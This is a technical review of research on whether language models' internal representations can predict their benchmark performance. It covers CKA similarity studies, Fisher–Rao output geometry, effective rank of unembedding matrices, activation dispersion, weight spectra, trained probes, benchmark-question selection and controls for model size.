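*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, a benchmark that puts 24 similarity measures through six tests on language models, image models and networks that process graphs. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph networks, and no measure did well everywhere. One test used ten models that differed only in random seed to check whether less similar pairs also differed more in accuracy. In the three example settings detailed in the paper, none of the 24 measures had a correlation above 0.42, and CKA's was −0.06 for BERT. The measures better predicted how much two models' individual answers differed, with CKA reaching a correlation of 0.48 for BERT. This makes sense, since two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

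### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. Their main analysis used 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they used two more, with 70 and 72 billion, to check whether the results held at larger scale. They gave the models 200 problems each from GSM8K (math), ARC-Challenge (science), HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For every problem, they recorded each model's activations at the last token and whether its answer was correct. They then averaged CKA over the 91 pairs of models.

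| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| 201 problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| 224 problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision point | 0.274 |
| Untrained networks | 0.864 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 |

Models were more alike on the problems they failed than on the problems they solved, the opposite of what we would expect if similarity reflected a shared understanding. Chance inflation of CKA does not explain this, because the nearest-neighbor score showed the same pattern (0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones) and its chance level is only about 0.02. The pattern also held when Usama and Chang added the two largest models (0.901 and 0.839). CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

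Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over harder problems, which makes their activations less distinctive. Attention was more spread out on harder problems in the six models they checked, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value, but they did not test whether this causes the similarity.

Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang explain this by saying that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics. These differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled. Some of the pooled difference may therefore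 come from how the four kinds of problem are mixed in the hard and easy groups, since clusters of very different inputs raise CKA. A capability score based on similarity would have to count high similarity as a good sign in mathematics and a bad one in science.

The decision point is the layer at which a probe can first predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. CKA between models drops after this layer, by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs, and Usama and Chang conclude that models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently. The size of the drop is uncertain, however, because the paper reports a CKA of 0.274 after the decision point but 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

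The result for untrained networks is also puzzling. It suggests that training makes models less alike, as does the nearest-neighbor score (0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained ones). But Tang and colleagues, using debiased CKA, found that trained models were more alike than models with random weights. Uncorrected CKA could explain part of the disagreement, but not the nearest-neighbor result. In both studies, much of the similarity between language models exists without any training.

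The evidence is weakest for the claim that shared information plays almost no part in producing answers. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9%. They also do not describe how a probe trained on a model of one width can be applied to a model of a different width.

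They then removed the directions that the probe relied on, and only 1.5% of the models' answers changed. This test covered just the five problems that all 14 models had solved, which gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer. In a wider test, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, 5.5% of answers changed. Even that result is limited, because the directions predict whether the model will be right, which may only reflect how easy the question is. A model can solve a problem without using an internal estimate of its difficulty, so the effect of removing that estimate is weak evidence about whether models share the information they do use.

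### Geometry that the outputs determine

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, avoids the problem with rescaled features by comparing the probabilities that models give to possible next tokens. The method records these probabilities for a set of texts and measures, within each model, how far apart every two texts are. The measure is the Fisher–Rao distance between their probabilities *p* and *q*:

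distance = 2 arccos(Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ))

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) after text 1, (0.5, 0.5) after text 2 and (0.1, 0.9) after text 3. The distance is 0.93 between texts 1 and 2 and 1.85 between texts 1 and 3. As in RSA, a rank correlation then measures how similarly two models order the pairs of texts by distance. The models do not need a common vocabulary, and changes to a hidden layer that later layers undo do not affect the result.

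Agreement averaged 0.88 across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. It was 0.62 for middle-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. The last two figures are a further reason to doubt that models diverge sharply in their late layers, although Picozzi used ordinary text and a different measure.

Picozzi also transferred a probe between models, with much clearer success. The probe sorted texts into eight semantic categories and was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 72% on its own model and 12.5% for guessing. Usama and Chang's probe was also 66% accurate, but guessing would have been almost as accurate on their task.

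Much of the agreement follows from the models' task, because two models that predict real text accurately must give similar probabilities, and therefore similar distances. Picozzi proves a lower limit on agreement that depends on how close the models' probabilities are. For pairs with the same tokenizer, the limit was 0.61 to 0.67 and the measured agreement was 0.76 to 0.83.

The evidence that this geometry tracks capability is weaker. In one family of models, the distance between the models' sentence completions and people's fell from about 0.34 at 70 million parameters to 0.30 at 2.8 billion. That is a small improvement for a 40-fold increase in size, and closeness to human completions is a poor measure of models that outperform people. It is also hard to tell from a model's probabilities for one next token whether it can carry out a long proof or programming task.

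The same idea applies inside a network, where a change in activations can be measured by its effect on the output. Raising the second hidden unit by 0.3 in network 2 or by 0.1 in network 1 changes the output by 0.1. Measured this way, the two networks no longer differ. Picozzi's formula for small changes closely predicted the change in output probabilities. In 99 tests on 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.000.

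### What looking inside adds

Picozzi's distances depend only on a model's outputs, so an outsider could compute them for a commercial model if its provider revealed the full next-token probabilities. Comparing models this way would need no answer key, but it would not show which of two disagreeing models was right.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested how much can be learned about a language model's activations from its answers alone. They gave eight models a noun and 16 candidate words, and asked for the two candidates most closely related to the noun. They repeated this until every noun in a list of 5,000 had appeared with every other, then built a table of similarities from the models' choices alone. They also asked the models for free associations, and collected over 17 million responses in all.

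The forced choices had an average correlation of 0.43 with the similarities in the same model's activations, and the free associations 0.18. The average of the other models' activations had a correlation of 0.74. Schiekiera and colleagues then predicted a model's activations from that average and two standard sets of word similarities. Including the model's forced choices added only 0.022 to the share of variance explained. So we can learn something about a model's internal organization from its choices, but mostly what it has in common with other models. The study covered only common English nouns.

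Measures such as CKA depend on more than a network's outputs, so they can give different values for networks that behave identically and cannot rank those networks by what they do. But researchers can only check that networks behave identically on the inputs they test. Many of Braun and colleagues' solutions agree on all the training data but differ on kinds of input that the data did not include. In their digit networks, adding unused units or rescaling existing ones left the outputs unchanged but made the networks less robust, so random noise in the weights caused more errors.

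Looking inside a network can also reveal an ability that it does not use. If the correct answers are *a*, the network that answers with *b* scores 50%, the same as guessing, but its hidden layer contains *a*, and changing two output weights would raise its score to 100%. A probe for *a* would reveal this ability despite the low benchmark score.

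## Predicting performance from internal measurements

An internal measurement could substitute for a benchmark if it reliably predicted the benchmark's scores. Some researchers compute a number from a network's weights or activations, without an answer key, and check whether that number rises or falls as models improve. One such number, how closely a language model's representations align with an image model's, tracked benchmark scores for earlier language models but not for newer ones. Other researchers use graded answers to train a small model to predict, from a network's activations, which problems the network will solve.

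### Effective rank

A language model's last weight matrix, the unembedding matrix, turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its singular values measure how much it scales activations along each of its main directions. If one singular value is far larger than the others, the scores depend mostly on a single direction.

Effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread. To compute it, divide each singular value by the total of all of them, which gives its share *p*ₖ. Then

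effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

If four singular values all equal 4, each has a share of 0.25 and the effective rank is 4.0, the maximum for four values. Singular values of 13, 1, 1 and 1 have the same total, but their shares are 0.81, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, and the effective rank is 2.0. Dividing each effective rank by the number of singular values gives 100% and 50% of the maximum, so researchers can compare matrices of different widths.

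Some small Pythia models get worse late in training, and earlier studies attributed this to the low effective rank of their unembedding matrices. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, point out that this evidence came only from Pythia, and that nobody had varied the training conditions to find out what causes low rank. They trained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying the weight decay, the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update).

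Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Among those with 4 million parameters, it ranged from 10% to 80%. The models with the highest loss did not have the lowest effective rank.

| Change in training | Effective rank | Performance |
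|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Improves, then gets worse |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worse for the smallest models, often better for larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | Barely changes | Better for small models, worse for large ones |
| Learning rate kept higher at the end of training | Rises | Gets worse |
| More training text | Rises | Improves |

More training text raised both effective rank and performance, which helps explain why the two are often correlated. But the other settings could raise the rank without improving the model. Small batches, for example, probably lower the rank because common words dominate each update and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. The effect of training text is not entirely clear either, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed, so models trained on more text also had larger batches.

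A model with a high effective rank does not necessarily perform well, because untrained models have a high effective rank too. A matrix of random numbers with many more rows than columns has nearly equal singular values, so its effective rank is close to the maximum.

Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined the Pythia result, in which the loss of Pythia-14M rose near the end of training just as its effective rank fell sharply. They trained a model with nearly the same design on the same schedule, and neither happened. Another version, trained with small batches and less text, ended up with a much lower rank, but its loss did not rise. Low rank alone therefore does not explain why the Pythia models got worse.

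Loss on familiar text predicted how well a model would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than effective rank did. Neither reliably predicted how well a model would learn from further training on Python code. Effective rank was more useful for predicting the damage from quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. The models with the lowest effective rank lost the most performance.

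Two other measures of the matrix's geometry were no better at predicting performance. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that such measures mainly reflect training choices, and that researchers should compare them only between models trained with the same settings. Outsiders rarely know those settings for commercial models. However, the study covered only very small models, and batch size affected the rank less in the larger of these, so the problem may be milder in models with billions of parameters.

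### Spread of activations

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, got more encouraging results from a measure of how spread out a model's activations are. They take the final-layer activations for a set of texts and average the cosine distance over all pairs:

spread = average of (1 − cosine of the angle between two activations)

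If three activations point at 0°, 10° and 20°, their spread is 0.03. If they point at 0°, 60° and 120°, it is 0.83.

Li and colleagues collected 100,000 passages of text and sorted them by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. (A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens.) They then divided the passages into groups and measured each group's spread. In models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families, passages that the model predicted well were more spread out than passages it predicted badly.

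This result compares different texts within one model, so it does not establish that a model with more spread predicts better than a model with less. The same is true of the benchmark test in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. The test sorted a model's answers into right and wrong, then assembled sets of 100 questions with a chosen share of right answers. The higher the share, the more spread out the activations were. The abstract on the website of ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, claims that spread can predict accuracy in new domains. The longer text claims only that spread can rank examples by difficulty.

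Li and colleagues also compared models with each other, using a related measure that requires no text at all. For mathematics, they took the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to digits and added two averages:

gap = distance between digits + distance between digits and everyday words

Ranking nine Qwen models by this gap gave the same order as ranking them by their scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The analysis was repeated for programming, using Python keywords. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, had a larger gap and a higher programming score than Llama 2 at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Size cannot explain that difference, since the models in each pair have the same number of parameters.

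Li and colleagues recommend the gap only for a first screening of models from one family with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), which is about as much as these comparisons support. Kulkarni and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the geometry of their models' final-layer activations varied little and did not account for differences in performance. The two studies are compatible, since a model can spread out the texts it predicts well even if the average spread is about the same in good and bad models.

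Spread may contribute to performance as well as correlate with it. When Li and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushed activations apart, spread increased and perplexity fell. But a developer could also use this term just to raise a model's spread score.

### Weight spectra

Some researchers examine the singular values of a network's weight matrices, known as its weight spectrum. The weights of an untrained network are random, and no singular value is much larger than the rest. After training, a few are often much larger, and the spectrum has a heavy tail, meaning that the number of values above a threshold falls only as a power of the threshold. If that power is 2, doubling the threshold leaves a quarter as many values, whereas under a bell curve, doubling a high threshold would leave almost none.

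According to *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), Martin and Mahoney found heavy tails in the weights of trained models, and their theory can be used to predict trends in quality without training or test data. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) looks for a statistical explanation and plots a weight-based measure against test accuracy for image models, Pythia models and Qwen3.5 models.

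In principle, anyone who can download a model can compute its weight spectra, because this requires no inputs or labels. But the plots treat each set of models separately, and the Pythia models differ mainly in size, so a trend among them could reflect size.

Heavy tails make a spectrum uneven, and an uneven spectrum, such as 13, 1, 1 and 1, has a low effective rank. If heavy tails and high effective rank were both signs of quality, the same matrix could look good by one measure and bad by the other. The claims do not strictly conflict, because the work on effective rank concerns the unembedding matrix and the heavy-tail theory covers weight matrices in general. But anyone who ranks models by their singular values needs to specify which matrices to use and whether a more or less even spectrum is better.

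### Latent performance profiles

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta et al., 2026) profiles each model with three measurements taken while running 100 prompts through it. These are the model's lowest uncertainty about the next token, the highest effective rank of its activations, and their highest participation ratio (the measure of spread that also determines the chance level of CKA).

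Their effective rank is not comparable with Kulkarni and colleagues'. It describes activations instead of weights, and they compute it from the covariance matrix, which squares the singular values. An activation matrix with singular values of 13, 1, 1 and 1 would have an effective rank of 1.1 by their method and 2.0 by Kulkarni and colleagues'.

Chakraborty and colleagues profiled eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and compared the profiles with scores on three benchmarks. The rank correlations ran from −0.75 to −0.32, and most were not statistically significant. With eight models, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. All the correlations were negative, so models with higher effective rank tended to score lower. Kulkarni and colleagues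 found the opposite tendency in the unembedding matrix.

Chakraborty and colleagues interpret the weak correlations as a sign that benchmarks miss important properties of models. The internal measurements may instead have little to do with capability. To support their interpretation, the researchers wrote two new tests. In one, models must recognize and resolve ambiguous sentences, and in the other, they must continue patterns such as DYDYDY. Scores on these tests did correlate with the profiles.

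This is weak evidence, because the researchers designed the tests around the measurements and used only eight models. Their account of the results is also inconsistent. They describe Mistral-7B's activations as more diffuse than Qwen-7B's, but later attribute Mistral-7B's high score on the pattern test to one of the most compact representations.

### Probes that predict success

A probe that learns from graded answers has a better chance of predicting performance, since it doesn't depend on a guess about which geometric property matters. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, built one for developers who want to follow a model's abilities during training. They used checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their procedure is as follows:

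1. Give a checkpoint a set of benchmark questions, and have it answer each one eight times. Grade the answers. If six of the eight are right, the label for that question is 0.75.
2. Record the activations at every layer as the checkpoint reads each question. Train the probe, which is itself a small transformer, to predict the label from these activations.
3. For a later checkpoint, record the activations on new questions and let the probe estimate the chance of success on each. The checkpoint does not have to write any answers.

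Liu and colleagues used a score called AUROC to measure how well the probe ranks questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model usually solves gets a higher estimate than one it usually fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Average of six benchmarks | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to the model's loss on the question | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
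| Linear probe | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Small transformer probe | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Unlike effective rank, the transformer probe was a clearly better predictor than the model's loss. It also remained accurate as the model trained further. A probe trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps had an average AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one.

The probe's main benefit is speed. A full evaluation of one checkpoint took 0.78 hours, while the probe took 0.05 hours, or about 3 minutes. Preparing the probe took 8.4 hours, so the probe saves time only if the developer evaluates at least 12 checkpoints. The savings are larger for the version of OLMo3 that reasons at length before answering, where the probe was 232 times as fast as a full evaluation.

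A probe can get a good AUROC just by recognizing which questions are hard, so a good AUROC does not show that the probe can compare models. Suppose a test has five easy and five hard questions, and a probe always gives the easy ones a 90% chance of being answered correctly and the hard ones 10%. Its predicted score is 50% for every model. If one model solves only the five easy questions, the AUROC is 1 and the predicted score is correct. If a weaker model solves only three of the easy ones, the AUROC is still 0.86, but the true score is 30%.

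Liu and colleagues also tested predictions of the overall score. For HumanEval, the probe's error was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 23 points when they estimated the score by grading the model on 2% of the questions. This comparison favors the probe because 2% of HumanEval is at most three problems.

The probe also learns to predict performance entirely from a benchmark's answers, so Step 1 requires an answer key and a complete evaluation of at least one checkpoint. Liu and colleagues even suggest that developers could train the probe on the same questions they want to evaluate, since they only need it to work on later checkpoints. The probe reduces the computation needed to repeat a benchmark, but developers could not build one for a task that nobody can grade.

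### Choosing benchmark questions from hidden states

Activations can also help researchers shorten a benchmark by choosing a few questions that represent the rest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning More from Less*, using ten source models that have already been evaluated on the whole benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues record the final-layer activations of ten source models at the end of each model's answer to every question. The models have different widths, so each gets its own linear map into a common space. A small network then reduces the result to 32 numbers. The researchers train the maps and the network together to predict whether the answer was right. Averaging these 32-number vectors over the ten models gives each question a position, and questions that affect models in similar ways end up close together. The researchers then sort the questions into clusters (for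 example, 20) and keep the question nearest the center of each.

A new model answers only those 20 questions. A simple regression then predicts its results on the rest from the share of source models that answered each question correctly. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions, the new model gets 14 of the 20 right, and the regression predicts 700 right answers among the other 980, the estimated score is 714 out of 1,000, or 71.4%.

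Zhang and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks with over 200 models. On GSM8K, ranking the new models by 20 questions chosen this way gave a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on the full benchmark. Twenty random questions gave 0.82 and 30 gave 0.87, so the method saved about ten questions. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 50 questions from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, chosen and random questions both gave a correlation of 0.91.

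Here, too, the activations help only because the researchers already have graded answers from the source models. The method does not use the new model's own activations, and the new model must still answer real benchmark questions to get an estimated score.

### Testing a predictor on unfamiliar models

Liu and colleagues attribute the probe's durability to a stable relationship between a model's activations and its success. They showed this relationship only for checkpoints of OLMo3-7B, which share a design and most of their training history. A probe for OLMo3 cannot take activations from a network of a different width as input without an additional connector. To compare models from different companies, a researcher needs evidence that a predictor works on model families that were not used to build it.

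Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tested how well measurements of a model's processing predict its accuracy in languages that have few benchmarks. They collected over 25 measurements that require no answer key, such as how the model splits up words and how uncertain it is about the next token. They tested 11 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on questions in English, Russian and eight Turkic languages, some in two scripts, for a total of 14 varieties.

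No single measurement had a correlation with accuracy stronger than 0.55. A combination of two measurements and the model's benchmark score in English and Russian predicted accuracy much better.

| What the predictor uses | What it has not seen | Share of variation in accuracy explained (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Three measurements, no benchmark score | One language | 0.47 |
| Two measurements and the English and Russian score | One language | 0.75 |
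| Two measurements and the English and Russian score | One model | 0.55 |
| Only the word-splitting measurement and the English and Russian score | One model | 0.67 |

Without the benchmark score, the predictor could identify which languages a given model handles better, but it could not rank the models against each other. This is a problem for comparing capabilities without a benchmark.

The last two rows show what can go wrong with a new model. Dropping the uncertainty measurement improved the prediction, which suggests that the relationship between uncertainty and accuracy differs between model families. Even this test was not very strict, because when Galyukshev and Alimova held out one Qwen model, the predictor could still learn from the other three.

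The predictor also underestimated the performance of the strongest model, Qwen3.5-35B, by almost 10 percentage points on average. Such errors matter a lot for the newest models, which are often better than any model in a predictor's training data.

In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) use a stricter test. They group about 95 models into families, such as all the versions of Llama, and predict each family's scores using only data from the other families. Their method compares a new model's answers to a few questions with the stored answers of earlier models, then estimates its score from the scores of models that answered similarly. It does not use activations. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

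| Method | LegalBench, 1 question | MATH, 4 questions | MATH, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other models | 9.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| New model's score on the chosen questions | 46.2 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| Prediction from similar answers | 9.0 | 10.5 | 7.0 |

These results show why the method should be compared with simple baselines. On LegalBench, its error from a single question is 9.0 points, only slightly better than guessing the other models' average. On MATH, the method helps with 4 questions, but with 64 questions the model's own score is more accurate.

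*On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for estimates of Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ten datasets. Of the methods with no fitted model, the best was to assume that accuracy on new questions would equal average accuracy on similar graded questions. The worst was to use the model's average confidence, which was off by an average of 29 points because the model was overconfident. Methods that learned a relationship between uncertainty and accuracy did best overall, but they too required graded answers.

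An internal measurement should predict a model's performance better than at least three simple predictors: the average score of other models, the model's loss, and its score on a few questions. If activations predict performance no better than the model's answers to ten questions, there is little reason to record them.

### Controlling for model size

Larger models tend to be more capable, and many internal measurements also change with model size. A measurement can therefore correlate with accuracy even if it reflects only the number of parameters. This seems to be largely why raw CKA correlated with capability.

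A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related once the effect of a third is removed. For a measurement *m*, accuracy *a* and size *s*, it is

partial correlation = (*r*ₘₐ − *r*ₘₛ*r*ₐₛ) / √((1 − *r*ₘₛ²)(1 − *r*ₐₛ²))

Suppose the correlation is 0.80 between the measurement and accuracy, 0.90 between the measurement and size, and 0.85 between accuracy and size. The partial correlation between the measurement and accuracy, controlling for size, is then (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.035 / 0.23 ≈ 0.15.

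A correlation of 0.80 means that the measurement shares 64% of its variation with accuracy. A partial correlation of 0.15 after controlling for model size means that the measurement accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation. The number of parameters is usually public for open models, so a researcher could predict accuracy nearly as well from that number alone.

The partial correlation is sensitive to small errors. If the correlation between the measurement and size were 0.85 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.28 instead of 0.15. Many of these studies compare only about ten models, which is too few to distinguish 0.15 from 0.28, or either from zero. The formula also removes only the linear effect of size. Capability usually rises more steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters than with the number, so the logarithm is the better measure of size.

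The alternative is to compare models of the same size, as Li and colleagues did with CodeLlama and Llama 2. Size leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained. In Galyukshev and Alimova's tests, Gemma-2-9B averaged 25% on the Turkic languages, while Qwen2.5-3B averaged 35% with a third as many parameters.

### The same value in every model

Even a measurement that tracks accuracy after controlling for model size may not be comparable between models. In psychology, a test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. Similarly, for an internal measurement to be comparable, a given value must imply the same capability in every model.

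Consider two families of three models, with the following made-up values:

| | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 50%, 60%, 70% | 40%, 50%, 60% |
| Family B | 70%, 80%, 90% | 40%, 50%, 60% |

Within each family, effective rank predicts accuracy perfectly, but an effective rank of 70% corresponds to 60% accuracy in family A and 40% in family B. Although the correlation across all six models is 0.63, ranking them by effective rank would put some in the wrong order. Training family B with larger batches could produce this kind of difference between the families, since Kulkarni and colleagues found that larger batches raise effective rank without necessarily improving the model.

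Galyukshev and Alimova found that the more a model's uncertainty varied from question to question, the less accurate it tended to be. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.54 across all models, but was stronger within four of the five families, reaching 0.82 for Llama. We would expect this pattern if each family had its own scale.

Galyukshev and Alimova could explain some of the mismatches between uncertainty and accuracy. Gemma-2-9B had unusually steady uncertainty in Tatar, which normally indicates that a model knows the language well, but it got only 10% of the questions right. Many of its answers were cut off too early for its uncertainty to vary much. Qwen3.5-35B was the most accurate model, yet it was more uncertain on average than an older Qwen model in most languages. Galyukshev and Alimova think this is because Qwen3.5-35B sends each token through only part of the network, which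 may spread probability over more possible answers.

A researcher can check for invariance by fitting a separate line relating the measurement to accuracy for each model family. If the lines coincide, the measurement can rank models across families. If they don't, the researcher needs benchmark scores from every new family to find its line, and the measurement can only interpolate between those scores. None of the measurements in this section has passed such a test across many families.

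### Access to activations

Effective rank and weight spectra require a model's weights, and spread and probes require its activations. The developers of the strongest closed models of late 2026 give outsiders neither.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) taught models to respond "left" or "right" to made-up words such as "baf", then reversed all the correct responses without warning. A model that infers the hidden rule can correct its responses to every word after one mistake. When open models from the Llama and Qwen families did this, their activations represented the hidden rule separately from the words.

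Closed models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally managed it more often than the open ones. But Zeng and Wang could only observe the closed models' responses, so they have no internal measurements for the models that did best. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the same geometry would distinguish the closed models from each other.

Developers can take these measurements themselves, so a tool like Liu and colleagues' probe suits them well. If a company published such measurements for a closed model, outsiders could not recompute them, though they can usually check the model's score on a public benchmark by running it themselves. Methods that need only a model's answers can be checked on closed models too. Helm and colleagues note that evaluators often lack access to a model's internals, and designed their method for that situation. Zhang and colleagues' method also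 works on closed models, because only its ten source models have to be open.
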